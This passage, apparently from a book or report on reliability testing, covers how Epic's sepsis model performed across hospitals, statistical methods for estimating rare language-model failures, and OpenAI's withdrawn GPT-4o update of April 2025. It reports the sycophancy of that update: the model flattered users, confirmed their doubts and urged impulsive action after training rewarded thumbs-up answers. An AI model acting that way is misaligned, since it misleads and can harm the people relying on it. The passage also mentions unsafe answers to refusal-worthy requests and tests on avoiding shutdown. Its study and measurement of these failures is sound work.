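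Epic and the Michigan team also judged the model against different definitions of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal health agencies use.

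*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), a later study at the same hospital, showed how much the timing matters. The AUROC was 0.87 with every score up to discharge included, but 0.62 with only the scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. With only those from before clinicians had ordered any related test or treatment, it was 0.47, slightly worse than chance. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, so part of its apparent skill came from doctors already suspecting an infection.

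### The revised model

Epic released a new version of the model in 2022. According to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review, the company also adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. Hospitals can now train the model on their own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with a total of 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

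These figures come from Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, who tested the new version on 227,091 encounters in four health systems. Each had trained the model on local data. To compare them, the researchers set each system's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases:

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold needed | Correct alerts |
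|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, but the sites still differed by far more than chance would explain. Each AUROC has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.01, while the gap between Michigan and Cleveland is 0.10. With these thresholds, a score of 20 would trigger an alert only in Michigan.

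Local training also means hospitals no longer run identical copies. A test at one hospital now checks Epic's method of building the model, but not the model another hospital will get.

### Why hospitals differ

Each hospital has its own operational profile, and the mix of patients is a large part of it. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of the first version at nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, possibly because sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick patients. The revised model shows a similar pattern within one hospital group, Mass General Brigham. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found that the model's AUROC for sepsis in the next eight hours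 was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

A hospital's patient mix changes the share of alerts that are false, even if the model works equally well everywhere. Suppose the model catches 60% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients. If 7% of patients have sepsis, 31% of its alerts will be correct, but if 2% have it, only 11% will be correct.

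Hospitals also record sepsis differently. Singh notes that billing practices vary between hospitals and even between departments, so a model trained on billing codes partly learns local habits. Formal definitions differ too, and when Dutta and colleagues applied three standard ones to the same 198,494 encounters, they counted between 2,366 and 5,832 cases. Depending on the definition, the AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94, almost as wide a range as between the four health systems, although the model's scores were the same.

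The revised model is unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour and had no blood count. This removed 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. If we count these patients as missed, the model caught about 54% of cases at Emory and 42% at Michigan, rather than 60% at both. A hospital could therefore improve the model's results by speeding up its laboratory, without changing the software.

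Clinicians' responses also affect the results. The revised model seems to depend less on their suspicions than the first version did. Wong and colleagues found that its AUROC fell by at most 0.03 when they counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. Dutta and colleagues found a larger drop, from 0.89 to 0.75, when they counted only scores from before a doctor first ordered a lactate measurement, a blood test often used when sepsis is suspected. A model tested where doctors order lactate early may therefore perform differently where they order it late.

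### What ten thousand patients are worth

Differences between hospitals take the place of differences between units in a factory, so a company that wants to know how its model performs across the country has to sample hospitals. Patients at the same hospital share its laboratory, doctors and recording habits, so each additional patient there provides less new information than a patient from another hospital.

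Survey statisticians call such a group a cluster. Suppose a study includes n patients in total, with m from each hospital. The correlation within a hospital, ρ, is the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between hospitals. Then:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

The denominator is the design effect, the factor by which clustering reduces the effective sample size. For ten hospitals with 1,000 patients each and a ρ of 0.05, it is 1 + 999 × 0.05, or 50.95. The 10,000 patients therefore provide about as much information as 196 independent patients.

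If a model is wrong about 20% of patients on average, even a ρ of 0.05 means that hospitals' error rates have a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. If ρ were 0, each patient would count as an independent observation. If it were 1, all patients at one hospital would give the same result, and ten hospitals would provide only as much information as ten independent patients, just as ten inputs run on 100 identical copies each counted as only ten tests.

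The reason for the loss is that an overall average has two sources of error:

variance of the average = (variance between hospitals / number of hospitals) + (variance within hospitals / number of patients)

Adding patients at the same hospitals reduces only the second part, whereas adding hospitals reduces both. With a ρ of 0.05, the difference is large:

| Hospitals | Patients at each | Total patients | Effective sample size |
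|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 196 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 200 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,681 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1,963 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 6,897 |

With ρ = 0.05, data from ten hospitals can never be worth more than data from 200 independent patients (10 / 0.05), however many patients the hospitals treat. Epic developed the first version of its model on 405,000 encounters from only three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. With the same ρ and equal numbers from each system, those encounters would be worth about 60 independent patients as evidence of how the model performs elsewhere.

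Published results for the first version show the same effect. The 2021 Michigan study estimated an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.64. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined results from 11 sites with 24 times as many encounters as the Michigan study. Their interval for the average AUROC was 0.61 to 0.70, more than four times as wide as Michigan's. It was wider despite the extra data because it included differences between hospitals, which the Michigan interval left out because it applied only to Michigan.

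Even the wider interval is only for the average hospital. The 11 results ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, and their spread gives a rough 95% prediction interval of 0.50 (useless) to 0.79 (fairly good) for the next hospital to install the model. That may still be too narrow, because two of the 11 results came from overlapping periods at Michigan and the other nine came from a single network. The hospitals were also not a random sample. Many validations take place at university hospitals, which have the staff to do them, and the design effect cannot correct for the absence of other kinds of hospital.

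### Local validation as incoming inspection

Manufacturers often test each delivery of parts themselves instead of relying on the supplier's figures, a practice called incoming inspection. A hospital can do something similar by validating a model on its own patients before using it. Incoming inspection checks whether the delivered parts are sound, whereas validation checks whether the model suits the hospital's patients, records and routines. A successful test at one hospital therefore does not show that the model suits another.

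Mass General Brigham first matched the model's inputs to its own records and trained the model on about 250,000 past encounters. It then ran the model for five and a half months in 2024, storing the scores without showing them to clinicians. Dutta and colleagues also reviewed 35 patient records to check that their computer queries identified sepsis correctly. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model caught 82% of cases and flagged 21% of all encounters. About one in nine flagged encounters involved sepsis. Before any nurse received an alert, the hospitals therefore knew roughly how much extra work to expect.

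The measured workload also depends on whether the hospital counts patients or hourly predictions. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the revised model at three Boston-area hospitals without local training. When they used each patient's highest score, the model had an AUROC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for every true one. When they assessed its predictions hour by hour, it had an AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one. Nurses and doctors receive alerts during a patient's stay, so the hourly figures are closer to their experience.

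A silent test also cannot show whether accurate alerts help patients, so a hospital needs a separate study of treatment and outcomes. The Hospitalist (2022) reports a study of about 200 emergency patients in which Epic's model made little difference to how soon they received antibiotics.

Validation takes staff time and delays the model's introduction by months. Small hospitals also see too few cases for a precise estimate. The two smallest hospitals in the Massachusetts group, both rural, had only 102 sepsis cases between them during the silent test, or about 51 each if the cases were split evenly. From 51 cases, a hospital can estimate a detection rate of 60% only to within about 13 percentage points. Estimating it to within five points would take about 370 cases, or more than three years of patients.

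Local training is just as hard for them. Patel and colleagues report that Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters, and one of these rural hospitals would need nearly three years to collect that many. As part of a larger group, they could use a model trained on the whole group's records. An independent hospital could join others, but it would have to assume that its patients resemble theirs. Even 51 cases are enough to reveal a gross fault, such as a missing data feed that stops the model from detecting any cases.

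Researchers now widely recommend local validation. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to at least run a model silently, to budget for a full validation and continued monitoring, and to consider local training. Epic said in a statement quoted in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that local validation is consistent with its guidance to customers. But Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly introduce such tools without testing them internally.

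In May 2026 Bayesian Health, which makes a competing system, announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared an AI monitor that checks continuously for sepsis, the first such clearance. Hundreds of hospitals were already using Epic's model. Clearance applies to a product as a whole, so a hospital that buys a cleared monitor still needs to find out how it performs on its own patients.

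Monitoring becomes harder once staff can see the alerts. Under Sepsis-3, a case requires both a laboratory culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order them, a patient who otherwise would not have counted as a sepsis case may become one, making the model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues checked for this by comparing sepsis rates before and after the revised model was introduced, and found no significant change. But all four health systems had already been using alerts from the first version, so the comparison can't show how much alerts from either version influenced the diagnoses.

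## Language models that almost never fail: estimating rare errors

A language model's repeated answers to one question form a cluster, as patients at one hospital do. The model writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time, drawing each at random from the likely continuations, so the same input can give a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. F(x) in the formula for the probability of failure on demand, which was either 0 or 1 for a deterministic program, can therefore be any probability from 0 to 1 for a language model. Testers must decide whether to use their runs on new inputs or on repeats.

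### New inputs or repeated runs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of a test score into two parts. Applied to a failure rate, for n inputs with K runs each, the formula is:

variance of the estimate = (variance between inputs + average variance within an input / K) / n

The first part arises because some inputs are harder than others, and the second because results vary by chance from run to run. As with hospitals and patients, adding inputs reduces both parts, whereas adding runs per input reduces only the second.

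In Miller's example, the inputs' failure probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance between inputs is then 1/12, and the average variance within an input is 1/6. A second run of every input reduces the total variance by a third, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds. This table shows what 1,200 runs can achieve:

| Inputs | Runs of each input | Standard error of the failure rate |
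|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 1 | 1.4 percentage points |
| 600 | 2 | 1.7 points |
| 120 | 10 | 2.9 points |
| 12 | 100 | 8.4 points |

For a fixed number of runs, running each input once gives the most precise average. Repeating inputs is worthwhile if a new input costs much more than a run, for example because an expert has to write the question and work out the answer.

If testers draw a fresh input from the operational profile for every run, the runs are independent and each has the same overall chance of failing. The binomial formula and the confidence bound used at Sizewell B therefore still apply, even though the model's output is random.

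Running a model repeatedly on the same input can show whether its failures are random or tied to particular inputs, which its average failure rate can't show. Suppose two models each fail on 0.1% of runs. One has a 0.1% chance of failing on any input, while the other always fails on one input in 1,000. A user of the first model can almost always get past a failure by asking again, but the second model will fail on the same input every time.

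Testers can remove most of the randomness by lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks less likely words. Miller advises against doing this just to get steadier scores. In a true-or-false version of the example, every input either always passes or always fails at a temperature of zero. This eliminates the variance within inputs but triples the variance between them to 1/4, which repeats cannot reduce. In another of Miller's examples, the change raises the average score from 67% to 75%, so the testers would be measuring a different system from the one people use.

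Repeated runs are more useful for comparing two models on the same questions, because differences in difficulty affect both models and largely cancel out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that variation between runs usually caused more error in such comparisons than variation between questions. Averaging several runs can then show which model does better on questions of that kind, but not how the models compare on other kinds.

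Related questions also form clusters. In Miller's example, a reading test had 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages made the standard error three times as large, so the questions gave about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

### Stress tests with repeated prompts

Hardware engineers often run components at high temperature or humidity so that weaknesses appear sooner. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) adapts this idea to language models by sending a model the same prompt many times at several temperature settings, treating each run as an independent trial and counting the unsafe answers.

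The main experiment used about 225 prompts from a safety benchmark and four models. Each model answered every prompt 100 times at a temperature of 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8, for a total of about 153,000 runs. For comparison, Broadwater also scored the models in the usual way, with three runs per prompt at a temperature of 0. Models with similar benchmark scores had failure rates under repeated runs that differed by up to a factor of two. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, since the benchmark gives half marks for some answers and the repeated test counts only failures.

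Broadwater concludes that one to three runs per prompt systematically underestimate the risk. They do underestimate the number of prompts that *sometimes* fail. If a prompt fails on 2% of runs, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 6% in three runs and 87% in 100. But the estimated average failure rate over all prompts has the same expected value with three runs per prompt as with 100.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much these two measures can differ. They gave five models 313 requests that the models should refuse. Llama-3.1-8B failed on 1.6% of the requests when it gave its single most likely answer to each. After 10,000 random runs of each request, it had failed at least once on 74% of them. A request counts towards the 74% even if the model refused it 9,999 times, so the figure is not a failure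 rate.

The comparison with hardware testing is also loose. Accelerated life tests use a physical model to estimate lifetime in normal use from failures at high temperature. Broadwater has no such conversion. In a preliminary test of one model, raising the language model's temperature setting from 0 to 1 increased the failure rate only from 5.5% to 7.6%.

The repeated runs give good estimates for the 225 prompts but much weaker evidence about other prompts. If the correlation between runs of the same prompt were 0.5, each model's 22,500 runs at a temperature of 0 would have an effective sample size of about 450, and no number of additional repeats would raise it above 450.

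### Ten million runs

Failure rates of several per cent are easy to measure, but much lower ones are not. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, a different team from the Kim and colleagues who compared models' wrong answers, consider a model that is right 99.999% of the time. Its failure rate p is one in 100,000. The standard error after n independent runs is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. To bring it down to a tenth of p, testers need:

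n ≈ p / (p/10)² = 0.00001 / 0.000001² = 10 million runs

At one run a second, this would take 116 days. The testers would see about 100 failures, and the number of failures determines the precision of the estimate. With 300,000 runs and no failures, they could be 95% confident that the rate was at most one in 100,000, but they would not know whether it was close to that bound or a hundred times lower.

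Kim and colleagues looked for a cheaper method using school arithmetic. They turned nine word problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, each with roughly 100,000 possible versions. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b at its low reasoning setting, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and found that failures were far from evenly spread. In three examples, one value in one blank accounted for most of a model's failures on a template:

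| Model | Value in the question | Share of inputs with this value | Share of failures with this value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | one part water in a ratio of sugar to water | 1 in 15 | 86% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2/7 of the balls are blue | 1 in 31 | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | a field of 35 hectares or square yards | 1 in 9 | 81% |

The Qwen model tended to convert cups to teaspoons unnecessarily. In one answer, gpt-oss calculated two sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24, and Gemini got 35 × 43 wrong.

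Kim and colleagues had each model answer every question several times and took the most common answer. This removes occasional mistakes but keeps consistent ones. If a vote of five runs fails whenever at least three are wrong, an input with a 10% chance of failure per run fails in fewer than 1% of votes, while an input with a 90% chance fails in more than 99%. Voting therefore concentrates failures on fewer inputs. With votes of 16 runs, about 99% of Gemini's failures on the field template came from fields of 35 units, and about 99% came from a yield of 43 per unit. Nearly all the remaining failures involved multiplying 35 by 43, which appears in about one question in 540.

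### Importance sampling

If failures are concentrated, testers can draw more of the inputs that are likely to fail and then correct for having done so. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Let P(x) be the probability of input x in the population that the testers care about, and Q(x) its probability in the test. Each failure then counts as P(x)/Q(x) failures:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × Σ F(x) × P(x) / Q(x)

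The sum runs over the N test inputs drawn from Q, and F(x) is 1 if the model failed on that run and 0 otherwise. If the test draws an input five times as often as it occurs in the population, each failure on it counts as one fifth of a failure.

Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of inputs overall, and a tenth of the inputs produce 90% of the failures. The failure rate is then 0.9% in this hard group and about 0.011% among the rest. Testers who draw 10,000 inputs in the natural proportions will see about ten failures. If they instead draw half their inputs from the hard group, they will see about 45 failures there. Each has a weight of 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, for a weighted total of 9. The other half will produce 0.56 failures on average, each with a weight of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, for a weighted total of 1. The combined total is again ten failures in 10,000, but the estimate varies less from one test to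 the next.

The saving is smaller than one might expect. The next table keeps the overall failure rate at 0.1% and draws half the test inputs from the hard group. The last column compares the number of runs needed for the same precision:

| Share of inputs in the hard group | Share of failures in the hard group | Reduction in runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 3 times |
| 1% | 99% | 26 times |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 330 times |

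Importance sampling greatly reduces the number of tests needed only if nearly all the failures come from a very small part of the input space. The few failures elsewhere have large weights, so they account for much of the remaining uncertainty. If testers left out the other inputs, their estimate would settle at 0.09%, with no sign that it omitted a tenth of the failures.

Reliability engineers used this kind of unequal sampling before large language models existed. *DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) applies it to other neural networks. It starts with a large set of inputs from real use that nobody has labelled with correct answers. Some of its methods reduce human labelling by choosing inputs more often if the network is unsure of its answer, then correcting for the unequal chances of selection. *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation*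 (Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues, 2025) adapts the approach to DistilBERT, a small language model that classified texts as positive or negative.

### Learning where the failures are

Testers don't normally know in advance which inputs are hard. Kim and colleagues find them with the cross-entropy method, which learns a suitable Q from the failures themselves:

1. Start by giving every value in every blank an equal chance.
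2. Draw a batch of questions, run the model and keep the ones it gets wrong.
3. For each blank, calculate how often each value occurs among the failures, using the weights P(x)/Q(x) to correct for the way the batch was drawn.
4. Move the drawing probabilities a tenth of the way towards these shares.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been ten rounds.
6. Mix the result with the original even distribution, which supplies between 10% and 50% of the final draws.
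7. Draw a test sample from this mixture and calculate the reweighted failure rate.

Step 3 reduces cross-entropy, a measure of mismatch between two distributions, which gives the method its name. The mixing in step 6 prevents any single failure from having an enormous weight. If a tenth of the draws come from the original distribution, no weight can exceed ten. Mixing also ensures that every question in the template can still be drawn.

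The largest saving was a factor of 156, for Gemini on the field template with votes of 16 runs. With votes of four runs, the saving on the same template was 6%. Most of the other savings were below tenfold, and the largest on any other template was a factor of 17. These figures count each vote as one run, although a vote takes up to 24 runs of the model. The comparison is still fair because both methods use votes, but the failure rates are for answers chosen by vote, while most users get an answer from a single run.

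Such precise estimates can separate models that look equally good on an ordinary benchmark. On a template about fish, with each answer decided by a vote of 16 runs, gpt-oss failed on 0.0254% of questions and the Qwen model on 0.0614%, or 2.4 times as often. On a benchmark of 1,000 such questions, gpt-oss would have a 78% chance of a perfect score and the Qwen model a 54% chance.

However, the ranking depends on the questions. Gemini failed seven times as often as gpt-oss on a template about popcorn, but gpt-oss failed nearly eight times as often as Gemini on one about dice. An overall comparison needs weights for the different kinds of question, and choosing them requires an operational profile.

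Kim and colleagues used relatively small models to keep costs down, so the concentration they found may not hold for the strongest models of 2026. They also built the input space themselves and made every value in a blank equally likely. Real users don't choose numbers that way, as the two estimates for the Pentium showed.

The method also needs failures to learn from. For nine combinations of model and template, Kim and colleagues found no failures among about 100,000 questions, so they could not apply the method. The lowest failure rate they estimated was 0.017%, which is 17 times the rate of one in 100,000 in their opening example. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that importance sampling over inputs often finds no input that triggers the rarest events, in which case its estimate is zero. If a model has two separate weaknesses and the search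 finds only one, the weighted estimate may look precise but still be too low. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) describes dangerous underestimates of this sort when engineers apply general-purpose methods to systems whose workings they cannot analyse.

### Rare outputs from a single input

Testers can apply the same reweighting to outputs. Angell and colleagues keep the input fixed and sample from an altered version of the model that fails more often. They weight each failure by how likely the original model was to produce that output. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000.

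*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) starts with two versions of a model, from before and after training meant to make a particular failure rarer. The method reverses and exaggerates the effect of that training until the failure is common enough to measure, then extrapolates back to the real models. One such failure is a line of code that compares two secret passwords in a way that could leak information. With about 1,000 labelled runs, the method estimated rates down to about one in 100,000. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates found by direct counting.

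Both methods need access to the model's internal workings or its full word probabilities, so an outside customer usually can't use them. They also measure only how the model's responses to a single input vary. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording of a request could change its failure probability by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for one wording may therefore be a poor guide to the failure probability of another.

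### Forecasts from the highest-risk queries

A company that tests 1,000 queries before release may receive billions afterwards, including some far riskier than any it tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict this risk from how the highest failure probabilities grow as the number of queries increases. They estimate a failure probability for each test query, even if the model has never failed on it, and base the prediction on only the ten highest.

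The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. If p is the failure probability that one query in n exceeds, Jones and colleagues assume that, for large n, −log(p) shrinks by a constant factor whenever n grows tenfold. Suppose that the highest probability is typically one in 10^6 among 100 queries and one in 10^4 among 1,000. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by another third at each step, it becomes 2.67 and then 1.78:

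| Number of queries | Highest failure probability to expect |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on model-written requests for information that a model should withhold. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared each forecast with the true value. Overall, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries.

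The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, much more than these percentages suggest. If 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have missed by a factor of thousands on average. Forecasts were far more accurate on multiple-choice questions about, for example, whether a model would avoid being switched off, with a typical error of about 15%.

In most of the tests on withheld information, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one specific sentence, which they could calculate without sampling answers. But a model can reveal the same information in many other words. In a smaller test, they sampled whole answers and looked for a keyword. The forecasts were again fairly accurate, with a typical error of about 50%.

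The forecasts assume that queries after release come from the same distribution as the test queries, and that the ten riskiest test queries already follow the pattern of the extreme tail. A test of 1,000 queries may miss a rare but very risky kind of query, and the fitted line would then reflect only the ordinary queries.

### Inputs outside the test space

Reweighting can correct a test whose inputs occur in the wrong proportions, as long as testers know the right ones. In the reactor example, class 3 made up 0.2% of the tests but 10.2% of real demands, so a failure in that class would have a weight of 10.2/0.2, or 51. If the tests had included no class 3 demands, reweighting could not have estimated the failure rate for that class.

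Kim and colleagues' templates leave out most possible questions, including those in other languages, those with misspelt numbers and those with irrelevant details that might distract the model. Their method can estimate the failure rate on the templates very precisely, but its confidence interval doesn't account for questions outside them.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) state this limit in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They estimated how often artificial prompts cause models to write extremely long answers, and the results varied substantially with how they generated the prompts. They therefore present their figures as a standard for comparing models, not as estimates of how common the behaviour is in real use.

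In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) try to make the test inputs more realistic by taking users' conversations with an earlier model and having the new model write the next reply. These conversations represent everyday use better than templates do, but Eshra and colleagues note that the method loses precision for very rare events. Old conversations also can't include uses that begin only after the new model's release.

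## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: testing when nobody knows the full range of use

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. It had done well in the company's tests, and the small group of users who tried it first had liked it. Four days later OpenAI began to withdraw it, because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and nobody could list everything they might ask it, whereas engineers at Sizewell B could list the emergencies their software had to handle.

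### An update that passed its tests

OpenAI explained the failure briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then at length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them rewarded the model during training for the kind of answers users had marked with a thumbs-up. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Besides complimenting users, the updated model confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

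The update went through four kinds of check before its release:

| Check | What it covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on fixed sets of questions | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide and health | Did not block the release |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |
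| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |

OpenAI released the update because the numbers were favourable, although a few experts were uneasy about it. The update reached everyone by Friday 25 April. By Sunday, users' feedback and the company's own monitoring had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

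### What the tests did not measure and whom they did not reach

None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, already had a section against it. OpenAI therefore had a specification but no oracle to check this part of it. Some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

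The trial with users drew on real requests, so its inputs probably resembled the operational profile better than any set of written questions could. Its weakness was that it judged answers largely by whether users approved of them, and users tend to approve of flattery. Training had used the same kind of feedback, so a preference for agreeable answers could distort both the model and the trial meant to check it, much as one software fault stopped both navigation units on Ariane 5. A trial with a hundred times as many users would have measured approval more precisely but had the same bias.

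Better measurement would still have left a gap in coverage. In its first account, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully allowed for how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. A month of flattering replies could change how someone sees a quarrel or a business plan, even if a single one does no harm. A one-week trial can't reveal an effect that takes a month to appear, however many people take part. Daniels and Tudor made the same point about running a million copies of a program for an hour each.

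Small trials also include few people in unusual situations. Suppose one user in 10,000 turns to the chatbot during an emotional crisis in a given week. Among 500 million users, that is 50,000 people, but a trial with 10,000 users would include one such person on average and have a 37% chance of including none.

The two gaps need separate remedies. Testing for sycophancy with single questions would supply the missing oracle but leave long conversations untested. A longer trial would include long conversations, but OpenAI would still misjudge them if it relied on thumbs-up ratings.

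### Why a chatbot's operational profile is hard to state

A chatbot's tasks are open-ended. Zhao lists some of what a profile of its use would have to include: what users want, their language and expertise, the earlier conversation, and the documents the system retrieves or receives. Records of past use help, but they contain few examples from small groups of users, privacy rules restrict what testers may look at, and only some users leave feedback.

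People also phrase the same request in many ways. A pocket calculator can ignore extra spaces in a sum, but rewording a question may change a language model's answer from right to wrong. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changes of format that left the meaning intact moved one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. He therefore divides the profile into two layers. One gives the probability P(d) of each kind of demand *d*, and the other gives the probability K(x | d) that users will express that demand as the particular input *x*. With F(x) as the chance of failure on that input, the total is:

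probability of failure = Σ P(d) × Σ K(x | d) × F(x)

The inner sum covers all the ways of expressing one demand. Suppose a model fails on 1% of neatly written billing questions and 20% of hurried ones, and a quarter of customers write in a hurry. Its failure rate on billing questions is then 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 20%, or 5.75%, but testers who write only neat questions will measure 1%.

Testing a chatbot is also difficult because its answers influence the messages users send next, whereas protection software at a power station has no influence on whether a pump fails. An update to a chatbot can therefore change the operational profile as well as the failures. If a more flattering model encourages people to confide in it, it will receive more personal messages than its predecessor, and tests based on the predecessor's conversations will contain too few of them.

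Use also changes for reasons unrelated to any one update. OpenAI admitted that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. Williams and colleagues later measured how often OpenAI's models misbehaved in real use from week to week. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in service than it changed from that model to the next. Some of this variation may come from changes to the system prompt rather than changes in use.

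### Reliability for specified users

Zhao responds to these difficulties by giving up on a single reliability figure for a model. He argues that anyone making a claim about reliability should state which users it covers, what they need, which version of the service they use and how uncertain the estimate is. A benchmark score supports such a claim only if someone can connect the benchmark's questions to those users' requests.

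Zhao also separates two purposes of testing. Debug testing is meant to find faults so that developers can remove them, and it deliberately favours difficult or suspicious cases. Acceptance testing checks whether a system is good enough for its intended use, so its cases should resemble that use. Zhao compares debug testing to a driving lesson, in which the instructor makes a learner repeat the hardest manoeuvres, and acceptance testing to a driving test, which is meant to resemble ordinary driving. A learner who fails half the manoeuvres in a lesson won't necessarily fail half of them on the road. Most benchmarks are closer to the lesson, because their designers choose hard questions.

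His example of an acceptance claim concerns a model that answers customers' questions about disputed bills but cannot change their accounts. Each whole conversation counts as one demand, and it ends when the customer gets an answer, gives up, reaches the length limit or is transferred to a human employee. A serious failure means materially wrong advice, disclosure of private account details or a false statement that the dispute is settled. The company accepts the model only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of conversations fail seriously.

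In Zhao's invented result, the estimated failure rate is 1.8% but the upper confidence bound is 2.9%, so the company should not accept the model. It has tested too little to know whether the model is reliable enough. Twelve failures in about 670 independent conversations would give these figures. If the failure rate stayed at 1.8%, the company would need roughly 1,450 conversations to bring the bound below 2.5%. It would need more if one billing error had prompted many of the complaints. With 20 conversations about each such error and a correlation of 0.05 between them, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95, which nearly doubles the number required.

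Narrowing a claim in this way is like keeping a robotaxi off roads where there is no evidence of how it performs. It suits a company that runs a billing service and knows its customers. OpenAI could make similar claims for particular groups, such as programmers or students, but it would need very many to cover everyone who uses ChatGPT. Testers who lack an oracle would also still lack one after naming the users. If the list of serious failures had omitted sycophancy, the April update could have met every claim. Zhao presents his approach as a research programme and notes that nobody has yet tested it as a whole.

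### A range of prior beliefs and a mix of tasks

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, including Zhao, 2025) presents HIP-LLM, a method for calculating some of these claims. It defines reliability as the chance that a model completes a given number of future tasks without failure, when the tasks come from a stated operational profile.

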